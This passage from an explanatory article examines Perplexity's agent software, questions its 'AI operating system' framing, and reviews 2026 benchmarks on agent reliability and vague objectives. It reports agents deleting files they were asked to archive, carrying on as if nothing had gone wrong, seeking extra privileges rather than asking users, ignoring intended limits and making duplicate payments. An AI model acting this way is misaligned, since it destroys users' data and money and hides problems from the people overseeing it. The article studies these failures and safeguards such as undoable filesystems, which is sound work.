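| Where a model reads files | Cloud | Mac for private steps, otherwise cloud | User's machine |
| What leaves by default | The request and the contents of files the agent opens | The request, possibly masked, and material that passes the Privacy Gate | No files or task data, according to Perplexity |
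| Who approves | The user, for sensitive actions but probably not for reading files | The user, for flagged material, within any limits an administrator sets | The user, before data goes to the cloud |
| What fails offline | Nearly everything | Planning and web research, so a new task can't start | Web research, online apps and cloud advice |
| Tasks it suits | Research and large projects without confidential files | Web research combined with private files | Routine work on confidential files, and work without a connection |

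## Does it take objectives the way an operating system takes instructions?

At Perplexity's developer conference in March 2026, Aravind Srinivas said, "A traditional operating system takes instructions; an AI operating system takes objectives," according to The Next Web. He was claiming both that users can state the outcome they want and leave the steps to the software, and that the software is an operating system. Either claim could be true without the other, since an ordinary app can also accept objectives.

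Srinivas had already made the first claim in February, when he told Goldman, "Even your mom can text on the app and delegate tasks." The best argument for it is that people already delegate to each other this way. A shop owner who asks an assistant for a list of unpaid invoices doesn't explain how to open the spreadsheet. Perplexity's orchestrator turns goals into steps, so the software accepts objectives in that basic sense. Establishing how often the result is what the user wanted is harder.

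On the second claim, Founderboat's *Aravind Srinivas CEO Perplexity AI* (2025) reports that Srinivas defined an operating system in an October 2025 podcast about Comet as the place "where processes are run and memory is being managed", and said people's lives have the same needs but no such system. He wanted Comet to be useful enough that "your work and life should run on it". That standard is about how much people rely on a product, so a good calendar could also meet it.

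Jerry Ma, Perplexity's deputy chief technology officer, has given a more technical version. His slides for an April meeting in Geneva, *The Computer, Reinvented* (Ma, 2026), show an "OS v2026" made up of models, sandboxes, search and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text). Ma argues in the outline of another talk, *Reimagining the Computer*, that the leading models now have similar average scores but different strengths, so good results depend on coordinating several of them. On this view, Perplexity Computer manages models for the user much as an operating system manages hardware for programs.

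### What an operating system does

An operating system such as macOS manages a machine for every program that runs on it. It divides processor time and memory among the programs, keeps them from interfering with each other, and enforces permissions. It also gives developers stable interfaces, which are standard ways to do things like open a file or draw a window. The table compares these functions with what Perplexity's software does.

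| Function | Perplexity's software | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating processor time and memory | Creates, pauses and copies virtual machines in the cloud | Real in the cloud; macOS does it on the Mac |
| Isolating programs | Runs cloud code in separate virtual machines and confines the local sub-agent with Seatbelt | Real in the cloud, using Amazon's Firecracker; borrowed from macOS on the Mac |
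| Enforcing permissions | Asks for approval and lets administrators turn off connectors | Its own additions to the permissions that macOS enforces |
| Offering stable interfaces | Provides connectors and tools for developers | Partly real, but the models behind them keep changing |
| Assigning models to steps | The orchestrator chooses a model for each step | Analogy to dividing up processor time |
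| Remembering the user's work | Memory and Brain store notes | Analogy to managing a computer's memory |

On the Mac, Personal Computer is an application, and macOS controls when its code runs and which folders it can open. If the user quits the app, every other program keeps working. The comparison to an operating system is stronger for Perplexity's cloud, which allocates and isolates computing resources, but only for the agent's own sessions.

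The two analogies fail because macOS preserves the result and an agent system may not. A spreadsheet program calculates the same total whichever part of the processor runs it, so users can ignore how macOS divides the work, but an agent's answer can depend on which model is chosen. When a Mac runs short of memory, macOS can move data to the disk and later restore it exactly, but the summary that replaces an agent's overlong input can lose details.

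Stability is another difference. Developers can usually expect the macOS function for renaming a file to behave the same way after an update. Perplexity changed its default orchestrator twice between February and May 2026, so the same request could produce different results in those two months, even if nothing had changed on the user's Mac.

TechSpot described Perplexity Computer as functionally closer to an operating system than to a chatbot. The comparison is fair because a chatbot doesn't run programs or manage sandboxes, but Personal Computer doesn't replace macOS.

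### "Clean up my Downloads folder"

Perplexity's pitch, as Cult of Mac summarized it, is that the user describes a goal and the system works out the rest. If the goal is "clean up my Downloads folder", the rest includes nearly every important decision. Suppose the garden shop's owner has 400 files there, including app installers, supplier invoices, photos and several copies of her price list. The agent has to decide:

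- whether a file's age, type or size makes it clutter
- whether to delete clutter, put it in the Trash or archive it
- which copy to keep if "prices.xlsx" and "prices (1).xlsx" differ
- whether to rename files and sort them into folders
- whether to open files to see what they are
- whether to reorganize existing subfolders, which could break a project whose files refer to each other
- when to ask the owner

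Even six yes-or-no decisions would allow 2⁶ = 64 different results. Here are two that both fit her words:

| | Sorted folder | Emptied folder |
|---|---|---|
| Installers | In a folder called "Installers" | Deleted |
| Invoices more than a year old | In a folder called "Invoices" | Deleted |
| Copies of the price list | All kept together | Only the newest kept |
| Photos | In a folder called "Photos" | Left where they were |
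| Files remaining | 400 | 90 |

The first result is useless if her Mac is almost full, because it frees no space, and the second is a serious mistake if she needs an old invoice for her taxes.

Saved memories or a plan shown in advance may help the agent find out which she wants. If the agent asks only just before deleting something, it has already decided what "clean up" means, and she may miss the invoices in a long list.

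Agents have made this kind of mistake with real files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, mostly while programming. Some agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. There was some permanent loss in 40% of the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where the reports described its reaction. People are more likely to report disasters than successes, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes happen.

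### Why an objective is harder to check

The instruction "Move invoice-march.pdf to the Invoices folder" is easy to check. The file should be in the new folder and gone from the old one, and anything else the agent did was not part of the instruction. With a longer list of instructions, the owner can compare each action with the list.

An objective doesn't specify which actions to take, so the owner needs a test of success. She might decide that the folder is clean when it contains no loose files and every invoice is in the Invoices folder. But an agent could pass that test by moving the invoices and deleting everything else, so she also needs to limit how the agent does the job, with rules such as "delete only installers" or with approval requests.

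*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using OpenClaw, describes such limits as a new kind of programming. It argues that the user's "program" is the policy that determines what the agent may do, under what conditions and how independently. The user still has to write these rules, even though she no longer writes the steps.

It is difficult to write every requirement in advance. An agent might add an unrequested item to a shopping cart, which a list of requirements is unlikely to mention. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking the whole record of a run for unwanted side effects, as well as the result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, found such effects with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space were free and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. When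 agents got stuck, they tended to seek more privileges instead of asking the user for help.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of unclear goals and unclear limits separately. It tested 20 model-harness combinations on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, background information or limits were vague or missing.

Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear limits lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that stayed within the intended limits by 73.0 points. These results show that agents often finish a job without working out the limits for themselves, and the finished work may give the user no sign of a problem. They don't show that the agents were disobedient, because the requests sometimes left out the rules the agents were judged by, and the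 test deliberately made forbidden tools available. One of the five models tested was GPT-5.6 Luna, which Perplexity made the default for scheduled automations in August.

Agents could ask about missing requirements, but they seldom do. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), users left out requirements most often when they wanted information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks and models, only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted, and 53% concerned one already stated. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the questions would mainly help the agents finish tasks and would leave most violations of the limits unresolved.

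Another approach is to make the agent's changes easy to undo. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The operating system provides this protection, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. YoloFS also lets the agent see what each command did and reverse it. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the harmful changes. With something similar on her Mac, the shop's owner could look at the cleaned folder before anything became permanent.

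### The same task, run again

An agent that has completed a task once may fail at it the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. An agent called Agent S3, using GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On about 42%, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a single demonstration could have given the wrong impression.

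This matters most for repeated work such as the owner's Monday report. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each report right, and one week's result doesn't affect the next, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For all 52 reports in a year, it is about 0.4%.

The researchers tested several possible causes. Removing the randomness from the models' output helped two smaller models but hurt a third. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions raised this share for every model in the table.

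| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Feedback after failures, with up to five retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

The researchers wrote the clearer instructions using the scripts that scored the tasks, so they were in effect telling the agent how it would be scored. The feedback also drew on the scoring. A user with a vague objective has no such script, and has to decide what counts as success before the agent can benefit in the same way.

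Newer models are also inconsistent on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave agents five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code:

| Model | Fully correct at least once | Fully correct all five times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 tasks | 9 tasks |

Claude Opus 5.5 could solve more of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was more dependable. Someone who can check several attempts and keep the best might prefer Opus, but an agent working overnight on a Mac mini usually has to get the job right the first time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that more capable models were not always more reliable.

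### Long tasks on macOS

The most relevant test of long tasks on a Mac is *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine models on 300 tasks, with 48 on each of six platforms and 12 that combined a desktop computer with a phone. People needed an average of about 68 steps per task, compared with 15 in OSWorld. It scored the final state of files and accounts, so an edit that looked right on screen but was never saved counted as a failure.

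| | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The best result on macOS was 25.6 percentage points below the human one, or about 12 of the 48 tasks. On Linux, all three frontier models did better than people. The models may have been trained more on Linux, which OSWorld also uses. The tasks differed between platforms, but people did slightly better on the macOS tasks than on the Linux ones, so the macOS tasks probably weren't harder in general.

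Qwen 3.8 27B, which Perplexity has used in Portable Computer, completed one of the 48 macOS tasks. This suggests that a local model of this size would struggle to control apps through screenshots, even if it handles files well.

Some failures would have been expensive outside a test. In a simulated banking app, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a simulated travel app, an agent made five confirmed bookings, but one was a duplicate and one of the requested bookings was missing. A user who checked only that the money had arrived, or that there were five bookings, would have missed these errors. The test of success has to require that the transfer and each requested booking were made exactly once.

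Neither OSWorld nor OS-Omni tested Personal Computer. In OS-Omni, the agents saw only screenshots and could not run shell commands, the typed commands that can move hundreds of files at once. Personal Computer can work with files directly and use connectors, so it might do much better on a task like organizing the Downloads folder.

However, many of the OS-Omni tasks were closer to instructions than to objectives. One was to delete the second and third lines of a file, and another listed image edits in the order to make them. So the gap on macOS appeared even when agents had detailed guidance.

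### Improving models

Perplexity could reply that models are improving so quickly that these results will soon be out of date, and there is good evidence of rapid progress. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 long, repetitive tasks with only a general goal, such as filing an expense report from a pile of receipts. An agent based on GPT-5.4 scored about twice as high as one based on GPT-5, although the two also used different software. The GPT-5.4 agent still scored below people on every type of task.

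Progress of this kind should reduce mistakes such as clicking the wrong button or sending a payment twice, but adding an orchestrator may not be enough. When Wu and colleagues used one to give each receipt or exam paper to a separate agent, early errors spread to later steps, and dividing the work this way didn't help.

A more skilled agent also wouldn't necessarily know whether the shop's owner wants her old invoices sorted or deleted. A better model might infer this from her other files, or recognize that it needs to ask, which even GPT-6 Astra seldom did in *PersonaCUABench*.
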